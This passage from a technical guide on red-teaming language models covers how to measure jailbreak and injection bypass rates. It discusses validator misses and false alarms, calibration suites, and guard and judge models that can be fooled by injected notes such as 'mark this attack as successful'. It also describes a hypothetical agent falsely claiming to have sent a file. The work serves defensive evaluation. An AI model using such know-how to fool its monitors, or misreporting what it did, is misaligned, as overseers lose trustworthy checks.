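Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they reject 5% of real bypasses and confirm 5% of false alarms. If the validator flags 36 real bypasses and four false alarms, the reviewers would confirm about 34 attempts on average, nearly all of them real, and the count would still be a lower bound. If the validator instead flags 1,000 attempts, of which 40 are real, the reviewers would confirm on average 38 real bypasses and 48 false alarms. The total of 86 would be a lower bound only if the validator had missed at least 46 other bypasses.

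Human review is therefore safest when the validator is fairly precise. If most flags are false alarms, the team should have a second person check the confirmed cases, or use a decisive test such as searching the message log for the leaked secret.

An error rate of around 5% is plausible. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, rechecked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with the original labellers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful. The agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the remaining cases, or whether the labellers tended to be too strict or too lenient.

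Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the validator. Gao had two people label 80 responses in which harmless wording surrounded harmful text. They disagreed on five, all of which were harmful on closer inspection. In two of the five, a refusal sentence at the start had misled the labeler who got it wrong, as it had misled the automated judges. These mistakes would lower a bypass count, so it would still be a lower bound.

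A bypass count is not guaranteed to be a lower bound if the validator can count failed attacks as bypasses. For example, an agent might say that it has sent a confidential file when it has not, and both the validator and a reviewer who reads only the reply might believe it. Reviewers need evidence that the validator did not have, or they may repeat its errors.

A confirmed count is a lower bound only for the criterion the reviewers applied. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. Their count could therefore exceed the number of responses that would help an attacker.

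### Repeated tries can reverse the error

Misses and false alarms behave differently when a team counts goals with at least one flagged attempt. A validator that misses half of all bypasses may still catch one if the attack succeeds many times on the same goal. False alarms, on the other hand, accumulate. If every one of $K$ tries at a goal fails and the validator's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

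$$1-(1-\phi)^K.$$

If a validator has a 1% false positive rate and the attacker gets 90 independent tries at each goal, the validator would report a success on about 60% of the goals that the attacker never achieved.

The same validator can therefore give too low a rate per attempt and far too high a rate per goal. Suppose, in a separate example, that there are 100 goals. For ten of them, each try has a 40% chance of success. The other 90 are impossible. The validator catches half of all real bypasses and flags 1% of failures. On average, it would report the following:

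| Tries per goal | Goals with a real bypass | Goals reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 63.6 |

The reported number is too low with one try, almost right with three, and more than six times too high with 90. Comparing recall with precision still works, but the team has to calculate both over goals. With 90 tries, goal-level recall is almost 100% and precision is about 16%.

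The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and spread evenly across goals. But a validator may repeatedly misread responses about one topic and rarely make mistakes on others. The false alarms would then fall on fewer goals, and the goal-level rate would rise more slowly with more tries. In the extreme case, a validator with a 1% false positive rate could flag every response to one impossible goal in a hundred and none to the others, so only 1% of the impossible goals would be false successes however many tries there were.

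Errors can accumulate in the same way over a conversation with several turns. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the judge scores every turn, and a single verdict of "severe violation" counts as success. They estimate the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5% and conclude that roughly 5% of reported successes are spurious. But that calculation allows only one chance of error per conversation. If the 5% applies to each turn independently, the chance of at least one false severe verdict over their average of 4.5 turns is about 21%.

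Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Schwinn and colleagues examined Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

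Beyer and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Against Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the AutoDAN attack had a reported success rate of 61% with one response per goal and 96% with 50. Adjusting for false alarms reduced the one-response rate to 48% but the 50-response rate only to 95%. Most successful goals had several flagged responses, which were unlikely to all be false alarms.

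These results are compatible because one flag in 10,000 tries is weak evidence of a bypass, and 20 flags in 50 tries are much stronger evidence. But the adjustment by Beyer and colleagues may be too generous if errors cluster. At 54% precision, five independent flags would include at least one real bypass 98% of the time. If the judge had misclassified all five responses for the same reason, the five flags would provide little more evidence than one.

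A team can avoid both assumptions by counting a goal only after a reviewer has confirmed at least one bypass. The reviewer can stop at the first real bypass, so easy goals take little time. Goals with many false alarms take longer and need more care, because each additional response is another chance to confirm a false alarm by mistake.

### Three things "lower bound" can mean

So far, "lower bound" has meant that the validator missed some successful attempts. People also use the term when the search may have missed successful attacks, or when they have allowed for chance. Each claim needs different evidence, so a result can support one without supporting the others.

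Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of a validator that undercounts in *Extracting books from production language models*. They prompted commercial chatbots to reproduce copyrighted books and measured how much of each book came out. They counted only long passages that match the original almost word for word, so that they could be confident the model had memorised them. Shorter or looser copying was not counted, even if it also came from memory, so the outputs contain at least as much copying as the paper reports.

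They also make no claim to have extracted as much text as possible from each model. A more determined attacker might have extracted more, so their result is a lower bound in this respect too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that when an attack fails, there may still be a successful one that the search did not find. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on robustness to the best possible attack, and measured attack success is a lower bound on what that attack could achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teaming may also miss important classes of risk.

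This kind of lower bound applies to what an attacker could achieve, but not to how often attacks work. If a team confirms a bypass for 30 of 100 goals, at least 30 are achievable, and a better search could only add to them. The campaign's confirmed rate of 1.8%, however, describes attempts from one attack generator, and a cruder generator might succeed only 0.1% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an observed harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model.

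At least 1.8% of the campaign's scored attempts were bypasses, but the same generator's long-run rate could be lower, because the team may have drawn an unusually successful batch. The lower limit of a confidence interval allows for this. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to one prompt and calculated a 99% interval for the probability of a harmful response. The lower limit was zero at a temperature of 0.7, where they saw no harmful responses, and above zero at 1.0, where they saw four.

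Nazeri and colleagues then describe a lower bound that does not depend on chance. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, or piece of text, so the probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their program searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. If it found two different ones with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the total chance of harm would be at least 0.0004, and this bound needs no confidence level. The search can use unreliable shortcuts, because missing a harmful response only lowers the bound. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities and a validator that raises no false alarms. If the validator had wrongly flagged the more probable response, the guaranteed minimum would be 0.0001.

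An interval around the confirmed rate of 36/2,000 estimates $\eta\alpha$, the long-run rate at which the process produces confirmed bypasses. Since $\eta\alpha$ can't be higher than $\alpha$, any number below $\eta\alpha$ is also below $\alpha$. The interval's lower limit therefore accounts for both missed bypasses and chance, provided that the reviewers have removed the false alarms and the interval suits how the team sampled its attempts.

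A lower bound can also account for attacks the search never tried if the team counts goals rather than attempts. Suppose the team draws goals at random from a larger set, attacks each one and counts those with a confirmed bypass. The lower limit of a suitable interval, which allows for chance and for successes the validator missed, is then a lower bound on the share of goals in the larger set that the best possible attack could achieve. This does not work for the success rate per attempt, because untried attacks could have a lower success rate than those the team tried.

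A confidence interval around the raw count can lie entirely above the true success rate. If the team in Chouldechova and colleagues' example made 10,000 attempts on system B and the judge flagged 6,000, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 61%, although the true rate is 50%.

Removing the false alarms makes the lower limit safe to use, but not the upper limit. The upper limit of the interval around 36/2,000 is a plausible maximum only for the rate of *confirmed* bypasses. The true bypass rate could be far higher if the validator missed most bypasses.

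## Using a calibration suite to catch false alarms before they enter the count

Reading every flagged attempt by hand removes most false alarms, but only after the campaign has run. By then a bad validator may have flagged more attempts than anyone has time to read, or ended searches too early. A team can find the problem sooner by running the validator on a *calibration suite*, a fixed set of cases whose answers the team already knows. The suite includes failed attacks that look like successes, along with real bypasses to test whether the validator can recognise one at all.

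The scanner garak uses "calibration" to mean comparing a target's pass rate with the average for a set of recent models and reporting the difference in standard deviations (*Calibration*). This puts the target's score in context but doesn't test the detector. A detector that mistook refusals for successes would probably do so for every model in the set, so the comparison could hide the error.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

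Precision falls when real bypasses are rare, as it did for the GPT-4 judge in the earlier example. With $\eta$ for recall, $\phi$ for the false positive rate and $\alpha$ for the true rate, as before,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\eta\alpha}{\eta\alpha + \phi(1-\alpha)}.$$

If 2% of attempts are real bypasses and the validator catches 90% of them, fewer than half of its flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 2%. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.2% for the validator to reach 90% precision.

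Noumi and colleagues' hypothetical pattern matcher, with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, would do far worse. It looks for signs such as an agreeable opening or the first line of a numbered list, which are also common in harmless replies. If 5% of attacks succeeded, its precision would be about 0.14, so roughly six out of seven reported jailbreaks would be false. These figures are based on assumed rates, not measurements.

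In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) studied 13 automated checks on the output of a deployed AI agent that builds interactive software. The check that best separated broken builds from acceptable ones looked for script errors. It fired on 63 of 235 broken builds and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, a false positive rate of under 5%. But if one build in ten were broken, it would falsely flag 4.3% of all builds and correctly flag only 2.7%.

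### Adding a second judge

A second judge that checks only the flagged attempts can remove many false alarms. If the two validators' errors are independent, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Noumi and colleagues give their second judge a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The two stages together would have a recall of 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and a false positive rate of 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. Precision would rise from 0.14 to 0.57.

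The improvement depends on the second judge not repeating the matcher's mistakes. The last row below extends the example by assuming that the judge automatically agrees with 60% of the matcher's false alarms and assesses the rest independently. All the figures come from the model, per 1,000 attempts with 50 real bypasses:

| Validator | Bypasses flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
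| Pattern matcher alone | 45 | 285 | 14% | 90% |
| With an independent second judge | 38 | 29 | 57% | 77% |
| With a second judge that shares 60% of the false alarms | 38 | 182 | 17% | 77% |

Even with the independent judge, 67 flags would remain for 50 real bypasses, so the count would still be too high. The judge would mainly save reading time, since reviewers would read 67 transcripts instead of 330, but it would also miss about seven more real bypasses.

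Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same underlying model effectively work as one detector and take longer to run. They recommend a judge from another provider, a judge given a different type of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model can't fake. For an agent accused of leaking a file, searching the outgoing messages would probably add more than asking another model to judge the agent's reply.

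To test for shared errors, a team should run the second judge on the known failures in the calibration suite that the first validator wrongly flags. These false alarms are the only failures that would reach the second judge in the campaign, and it may accept most of them even if it wrongly flags only 10% of ordinary failures.

### Choosing failures that look like successes

Most failed attacks are easy to recognise, so almost any validator would score well on a suite of plain refusals. The suite should also include refusals that repeat the harmful request, like those misclassified by the tool Noumi and colleagues describe, and empty compliance, such as a reply that begins "Sure, here are the steps" and continues with general advice anyone could have guessed. The team's success criterion determines whether such a reply belongs among the known failures.

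For agents, good cases include one where the agent claims to have sent a secret but the logs contain no message, and one where it sends a message with the wrong secret. A team can make cases like these by changing one detail of a real bypass so that it no longer meets the criterion. The transcript still looks like a success, so the validator has to check that detail to reject it.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, used this method to test a scorer for AI code review. The scorer judged whether each defect reported by a reviewing system was real. Kwon first mixed in fabricated reports at three intended levels of difficulty, and the scorer rejected all of them. But many mentioned code that didn't exist, so rejecting them didn't require close reading. Kwon then took genuine reports and changed the location of the defect, reversed what the code did or altered a number. The scorer rejected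 all 12 altered reports and accepted 11 of 12 genuine ones, abstaining on the other.

That is better evidence than the easy fabrications provide, but only six of the 12 altered reports required the scorer to check the code. The other six stated that the code was correct, so a scorer looking for defect reports could reject them from their wording alone.

The suite should also include runs without an attack, because a target may do what the attacker wanted by coincidence. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested injections hidden in documents that two small Qwen models had to summarise. Some success checks looked for emoji, non-English text or a scam link in the summary. Biswas ran the same models on the documents without the injections and subtracted the rate at which these signs still appeared. This baseline was near zero, and the attack success rates were 41% and 43%.

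Subtraction would have more effect with a higher baseline. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time and the target independently shows the same behaviour in 10% of runs without an attack. The validator would detect the behaviour in 46% of attacked runs, and subtracting the baseline would leave 36%. This is slightly too low, which is acceptable for a lower bound. But the result could be too high if the injected text makes the coincidental behaviour more common. For example, an injection written in French might lead to a French summary even if the model does not follow the injected instructions.

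Subtraction corrects a rate but can't identify which attempts were real bypasses. Where possible, a team should choose a sign of success that is very unlikely to appear by chance. Garware (2026) does this in *Beyond the Patch* when testing whether software updates have closed known security holes in AI agent frameworks. Each run has a fresh token, and the test counts an effect only if the recorded token matches, so a file left over from an earlier run can't look like a new success. A red team could similarly plant a new random secret before each attempt.

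Some cases should contain text addressed to the validator, because a target's response may include an instruction such as "mark this attack as successful". Noumi and colleagues advise passing responses to a judge as clearly delimited data. When Biswas added a note telling a language model used as a guard that the content was safe, the model missed 31 attacks it had previously caught and caught ten it had previously missed. That test concerned missed attacks, but a note claiming success might cause false alarms in the same way.

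### Including bypasses the validator must catch

A validator that never flags anything has no false alarms. The suite therefore needs known bypasses too, even if its main purpose is to measure false alarms.

Kwon found a scorer that rejected 24 of 24 fabricated reports, which would have been a perfect score on a suite made only of known failures. But it accepted none of six genuine reports and called them all unverifiable. Kwon therefore measured error rates with a different scorer, which accepted all six and rejected 56 of 56 fabrications. The six genuine reports came from only three distinct claims, all written by one model, so they could expose a scorer that accepted no genuine reports, but they couldn't give a good estimate of recall.

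Xu found deployed checks that failed in opposite ways. A detector for blank screens fired on none of 149 acceptable builds, but also on none of 90 builds that people had labelled blank. A check for whether a build could be edited fired on 174 of 175 broken builds, but also on all 175 acceptable ones. Neither check helped distinguish broken builds from acceptable ones. Yet the editing check would have looked excellent in a suite of only known failures, as would the blank-screen detector in a suite of only acceptable builds.

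The known bypasses should cover the main ways an attack can succeed in the campaign. For an agent, these might include a leaked secret in the reply, the same secret in an email, and a forbidden payment with no sign of it in the text. Ten copies of the first would mostly test the validator's ability to detect a secret in a reply. Even a good score on cases the team planted doesn't establish recall on the bypasses the attack generator will find, which are likely to be more varied.

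### Keeping the answers out of reach

The team should split the suite in two. It can use one part to improve the judge's prompt or adjust a threshold, but should hide the other part's labels from whoever makes those changes. Otherwise, the final score may only show how well the team has fitted the validator to these cases.

The validator mustn't see the labels either. In the first version of Kwon's harder test, the case identifiers revealed which reports were false, and the genuine and altered reports alternated. A scorer could have done well without looking at the code, so Kwon discarded that version, gave the cases neutral identifiers and shuffled them. Kwon also checked the earlier fabrications, whose identifiers contained the word "SEED", and the scorer rejected all 12 with both the original and the changed identifiers.

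The labels need to come from evidence that the validator doesn't use. garak's developers test its detectors against a mixture of labels from humans and several language models. Model labels make a larger test practical, but a language-model detector might make the same mistakes as the models that labelled the data, and the test would count those mistakes as correct verdicts. In Kwon's study, a second model agreed with the scorer on all 40 reports it rechecked, which Kwon describes as agreement between models rather than verification. For difficult cases, a team should have people with access to the logs label them, or build cases in which the correct label follows from how the team made them.

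### What detector scores leave out

garak's developers report precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The developers rank detectors by F1, calling a score above 0.8 "excellent" and one of 0.2 or below "critical". When they have at least 50 labelled samples, they also estimate a confidence interval by resampling the data 10,000 times. Users can at least see how well a detector did on labelled responses, although the developers haven't evaluated every detector this way.

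The ranking doesn't show whether a detector's bypass count is likely to be too high or too low. A detector with 90% recall and 60% precision has the same F1 (0.72) as one with 60% recall and 90% precision, but the first overcounts bypasses and the second undercounts them.

F1 also depends on how common successes are in the test data. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. On a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, its precision would be 90% and its F1 would be 0.9, which garak's developers call "excellent". If only 2% of attempts succeeded, its precision would fall to about 16% and its F1 to 0.26, which they call "poor". The confidence interval wouldn't reflect this drop, because every resample keeps the original balance of successes and failures. A team should therefore take the detector's recall and false positive rate from the test, then use them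 to calculate its expected precision at the campaign's likely success rate.

### When to run the suite

The team should run the suite before the campaign and again whenever it changes the judge model, its prompt, the pass mark or the code that reads the verdict. A provider may change a judge it hosts for the team, so it also makes sense to mix some known cases into the live campaign. Kwon put fabricated reports at the end of the scorer's input, where they would also show whether the scorer had stopped reading early.

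Wan (2026), in *VAST*, provides a useful model for the tests themselves. VAST generates small web applications with planted vulnerabilities, for measuring how well AI agents can attack them. Every application has to pass four automated tests, which Wan calls gates. A red team could adapt them to test a validator and the systems around it:

| VAST gate | Requirement in VAST | Possible test of a validator |
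|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary use works and leaks no protected data | The validator doesn't flag an ordinary task without an attack |
| Reference exploit | A scripted attack succeeds without reading the hidden answer | The validator flags a known bypass |
| Negative boundary | An attack that omits a necessary step fails | The validator doesn't flag a near miss |
| Patch toggle | With a fix switched on, the same attack fails and ordinary use still works | The verdict changes when a fix stops the bypass |

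The patch toggle is especially useful because it changes only one thing. If the validator still reports success after the patch has stopped the attack, it is probably responding to the attacker's text or the agent's description of what happened. Requiring that ordinary use still works rules out a patch that stops the attack by breaking the application.

Wan reran all four gates on 359 applications, three times each, and every one passed. But passing didn't guarantee that an application contained the vulnerability in its description. A line-by-line audit of 12 groups of scenarios led Wan to withdraw seven groups that had passed the gates. One was supposed to process signed login tokens but only compared strings. Its scripted attack worked and the fix stopped it, so the gates could not detect the difference. A calibration suite has the same weakness if its author misunderstands the success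 criterion. Someone other than the author should compare a sample of the cases with the written criterion.

A validator also has to run on a case before its result can count. Xu found that the tests of running builds had skipped 144 of 895 broken builds but only one of 972 acceptable ones. The software had considered the skipped builds unsafe to test and recorded each skipped check as a pass. The four sets of builds came from one system and may overlap, but the difference was similar in all of them.

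Noumi and colleagues had predicted this pattern for red-teaming but hadn't measured it. In their notation, Xu's figures, which are for broken software rather than successful attacks, give a $u_1$ of about 16% and a $u_0$ of about 0.1%. A check that needed a running build could therefore detect at most about 84% of broken builds, however good its logic was. Xu recommends recording whether each check fired, ran without firing or didn't run.

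The same mistake would inflate a calibration suite's results. If the validator crashed on 30 of 100 attacks known to have failed and the software recorded the crashes as "no bypass", the team could report no errors in 100 cases after testing only 70. The team should run the suite through the same software as the live attempts and count only the verdicts the validator returns.

### What a failure should block

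The team should decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of validator error. If the validator flags known failed attacks as bypasses too often, the team shouldn't publish the validator's raw count or let it stop searches automatically. The team can still use the validator to find transcripts for people to read, as long as there aren't too many.

If the validator rejects known bypasses, the team shouldn't use a low count as evidence that the defence works. Bypasses that people have confirmed are real, so the lower bound still holds, but it may be far too low to be useful. The team should fix the validator and rescore the saved transcripts.

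Garware uses a stricter rule, under which each test includes an authorised action that should succeed, such as loading a permitted tool, and the result is inconclusive if that action fails. Otherwise, a program that rejects everything would appear secure. Garware also deliberately broke the test software in 12 ways, such as removing a function or making the program that records the effect fail, and ran two healthy scenarios. All 14 gave the expected results. A red team should test its own pipeline this way, because a missing log can look like a failed attack.

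But Garware acknowledges that the rule could also suppress a real violation if the authorised action failed for an unrelated reason. For a bypass count, it would be better to treat attempts without a verified success as inconclusive and keep the bypasses that have independent proof.

### How many known failures the suite needs

A suite of 100 known failures can expose a badly broken validator, but it can't show that false alarms will be rare in a large campaign. If the validator makes no errors in $n$ cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate runs from zero to $3.84/(n+3.84)$. For 100 cases, the upper limit is 3.7%. At that rate, 2,000 failed attacks would produce about 74 false alarms, more than the 40 flags in the hypothetical campaign.

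| Known failures tested, with no errors | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Expected false alarms in 2,000 failed attacks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 74 |
| 500 | 0.76% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 0.19% | 4 |
| 7,700 | 0.05% | 1 |

To keep the expected number of false alarms below one, the team would need to test the validator on about 7,700 known failures without a mistake. After the campaign, the flag count limits the number of false alarms more tightly than even a perfect score on the 100-case suite would, since a validator that raised 40 flags can't have raised more than 40 false alarms.

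These figures assume that the cases are independent and typical of the campaign's failed attacks. A suite of unusually difficult cases will probably overstate the false positive rate, so multiplying its error rate by 2,000 would probably predict too many false alarms. A team that wants both to diagnose the validator's errors and to estimate their rate needs a set of difficult cases and a separate random sample of ordinary failures. Runs without attacks can add thousands of cases with little effort, but they may be much easier to judge than failed attacks.

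Repeating the same few cases with minor changes doesn't help much either. Kwon tested four code-review setups on eight pieces of code, three times each. In 21 of the 32 combinations of setup and code, all three runs gave the same result. For one comparison between setups, the p-value was 0.017 when Kwon treated each setup's 24 runs as independent. It rose to 0.0625, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, when Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the independent units. Similarly, 7,700 refusals generated from ten templates might provide little more information about false alarms than the ten originals.

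Reading all the flagged attempts is the better way to remove false alarms from the hypothetical campaign. At two minutes each, the 40 transcripts would take 80 minutes, while reading and labelling 7,700 known failures for a calibration suite would take more than 250 hours. Reading the transcripts would also identify the false alarms in this campaign, whereas the suite could only put an upper bound on how many to expect. The team should still run a suite of perhaps 100 varied failures and a few dozen bypasses first, because it could reveal a broken validator before the team wastes a campaign on it.

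For a campaign a hundred times as large, reading all 4,000 flags would take more than 130 hours. Reading a random sample of 400 is a reasonable compromise. It would estimate precision to within about five percentage points, and the estimate would reflect the campaign's own success rate and the responses the validator wrongly flagged.

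## How many real bypasses validators miss, and how to find out

The hypothetical team still doesn't know how many bypasses are among the 1,960 attempts in its rejected pool. Recall in published tests of validators ranges from 6% to 97%, so the team can't borrow a figure from someone else's test and has to read some of its own rejected attempts.

### Recall on responses that people have labelled

The most direct way to measure recall is to run a validator on responses that people have already labelled and count the misses, as Gao did. Gao's 596 responses came from the set HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao's figures imply that a majority judged 270 of the responses harmful. Besides the HarmBench classifier, Gao tested three small general-purpose models, each with a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with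 the harmful request.

According to the human labels, 45% of the responses were harmful. The classifier flagged 53% of them, Phi-3.5-mini 36%, Qwen2.5-7B 8% and Qwen2.5-3B 3%. Most of the prompted models' flags were correct, so all three would have looked accurate to anyone who checked only the flagged responses. Sixteen of the 18 responses that Qwen2.5-3B flagged were harmful, but it missed 254 other harmful responses.

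These are weak judges by current standards. Gao tested no frontier models and didn't tune the prompts, so the prompt wording may have caused some of the misses. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers assembled the test set.

Mu compared six validators on two other labelled sets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including plain refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them successful jailbreaks, and leaves out refusals to focus on ambiguous cases. Mu used the same general-purpose model for the five validators that need one, so differences between those five come mainly from their prompts and scoring procedures. For some of the validators, Mu's accuracy, F1 and false positive rates are enough to estimate the numbers of misses and false alarms.

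The last column of the table compares recall with precision. A value above 100 means the validator would overstate the success rate on that set.

| Labelled set | Validator | Recall | Precision | Flags per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 117 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 80 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 19 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 7 |
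| Mu, JailbreakQR | JADES | 90% | 95% | 96 |
| | StrongReject | 88% | 92% | 95 |
| | HarmBench classifier | 86% | 91% | 94 |
| Mu, JailMeter-Eva | JADES | 92% | 87% | 105 |
| | StrongReject | 89% | 81% | 110 |
| | JailbreakBench | 75% | 65% | 116 |

JADES and StrongReject would slightly understate the attack success rate on one of Mu's sets and overstate it on the other. For JADES, this is mostly because the sets contain different shares of successful attacks. It missed 8% to 10% of successes and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of failures on both sets. More than half of the JailbreakQR responses were successes, so JADES missed more successes than it wrongly flagged failures, which lowered the measured rate. Only 22% of the JailMeter-Eva responses were successes, so the false flags outnumbered the misses and raised it.

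The HarmBench classifier would overstate the attack success rate on Gao's set and understate it on JailbreakQR, even though the two sets have similar base rates. One likely reason is that Mu counted "partially successful" responses as successes. Under a stricter criterion, some of the classifier's 30 or so misses would be correct rejections.

Mu's sets are small and entirely in English. JailbreakQR and JADES come from the same paper, so the labels and the validator may share assumptions about what counts as success. Reassuringly, JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the developers of a competing validator.

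A test on newer models found more misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks commercial models by how well they resist jailbreaks. GPT-5.4-mini scores each response for compliance, relevance and how many items it covers on a checklist of harmful details, and a response must pass all three tests to count as a success. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses to check this validator. It had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 failures (2%) as successes and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks (24%). The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. Requiring three passes probably explains much of why the validator missed real jailbreaks more often than it wrongly flagged failures.

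Misses of this size can have a larger effect on the final result because the leaderboard calls a jailbreak "universal" in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals there. If the validator misses a third of the successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. With randomly assembled attacks, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. The validator may be part of the reason. It can't miss a third of every attack's successes, though, because ten jailbreaks still qualified as universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

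Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models because the miss rates are similar. The rates are similar for Grok 4.3 (23%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%), but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no miss rate to compare because their labelled responses included no real jailbreaks. The better evidence that these two models resisted the attacks is that people read 100 randomly chosen responses from each and, after a second review, found no jailbreaks.

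Erez and colleagues measured how often validators agreed with an independent checking model, not their recall. In the 22 garak attack categories where validators often disagreed, garak's built-in validators, most of which follow fixed rules, agreed with the checking model on 72% of responses, and a prompted Grok 4.1 agreed on 89%. These figures don't separate misses from false alarms. Agreement also varied greatly by type of attack. On requests for malware, the built-in validator agreed with the checking model 21% of the time and Grok 4.1 agreed 95% of the time. On attempts to make a model repeat memorised text, the built-in validator agreed more often than Grok 4.1, at 88% against 79%.

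The checking model also makes errors. On 200 responses that one of the paper's authors labelled, it wrongly marked ten failed attacks as successes and missed four real successes. It is probably accurate enough to show that garak's built-in validators are often wrong, but not to estimate how many bypasses they miss.

### Why misses cluster

A validator's misses tend to cluster in particular kinds of attack, so a decent overall recall can hide a category in which it catches almost nothing. If the misses were random, recall would be about the same for every target and every attack, and comparisons between targets would still be fair as long as people had removed the false alarms.

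One reason validators miss problems is that their scoring rubric has no place for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and a separate program, the gate, decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none of them.

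The judge's written comments were much better at flagging possible bugs than the gate's verdicts. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these, 114 involved the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". None of them led to a failure, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge's scores.

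Zhang and colleagues looked for ordinary defects, not attacks, and their simulated conversations included an unusually large share of difficult cases. A single analyst identified the 23 defects. The catch rates of 22% and 0% are therefore poor estimates of recall in red-teaming. But a red team's software could easily discard a correct observation in the same way, which is another reason to run known bypasses through the whole pipeline.

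A detailed checklist can leave gaps too. FAR.AI built its checklists from ten responses that a jailbroken DeepSeek model gave to each goal, and a response has to cover about half of the harmful items to pass. A response that reaches the same goal by a different method might cover too few items to pass. Timm and colleagues don't say how many of the 58 misses arose this way.

Validators also miss bypasses when the evidence is spread over several turns. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply can be polite and fluent, and only someone who compares it with the contents of the cart can see the mistake. An attacker who collects a prohibited answer in small pieces creates the same problem for a validator that scores each reply separately.

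For a red team, the most worrying cause of missed bypasses is a blind spot that the validator shares with the target defence. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in training, where a reward model scores a language model's outputs to steer it away from harmful ones. The paper calls it a "systemic weakness" when the language model writes something harmful and the reward model scores it highly, so nothing in the system corrects the behaviour.

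The same overlap in a red-teaming pipeline would lower the validator's recall on real bypasses. Suppose a guard and a validator each miss 10% of harmful responses. If their errors are independent, the validator will catch 90% of the responses that get past the guard. If the validator misses half of the responses that the guard misses, its recall on real bypasses will be only 50%, but a test on harmful responses in general would still measure it at 90%.

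Some evidence suggests that language-model judges share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges and measured each one's accuracy on responses that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the four judges were 17% to 30% accurate on these responses, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would be about the same in both cases. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, because one wrong label makes every judge look wrong at once. Even so, agreement among several judges is weak evidence that an attempt failed.

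A judge with safety training may also refuse to grade the worst responses. For this reason, Mu used a model with its refusals removed. If the software records a judge's refusal as "no bypass", the most harmful successes would be the most likely to go uncounted.

Finally, the framing of a response can change the verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. Gao found that harmless text around the content flipped many of the prompted judges' verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier was much more resistant. Some jailbreaks produce such text as a side effect, so a validator may be especially likely to undercount their successes.

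Clustered misses can also affect which attacks a campaign tries. An attack generator that learns from the validator's verdicts isn't rewarded for successes the validator misses, so it will tend to abandon the approach that produced them. The campaign then contains so few of these attempts that even a careful audit may not find one.

### What people learn from reading only the flags

Reading only the attempts a validator flags measures its precision but not its recall. Medical researchers call a related problem *verification bias*. If only patients who test positive for a disease get the definitive examination, nobody finds out how many of the others were ill, and the test can appear to detect nearly every case.

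For the dataset behind *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an automated judge screened all the attack outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged. This limited costs, since most attacks fail. It was a sensible way to study false alarms, but the 6,642 labels can't show how many harmful responses the judge rejected.

The selection also affects the paper's best-known finding, that the four judges it tested were little better than chance. Screening had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. The same judges would probably be much more accurate on everything an ordinary campaign produces, but that accuracy would be weak evidence about their recall.

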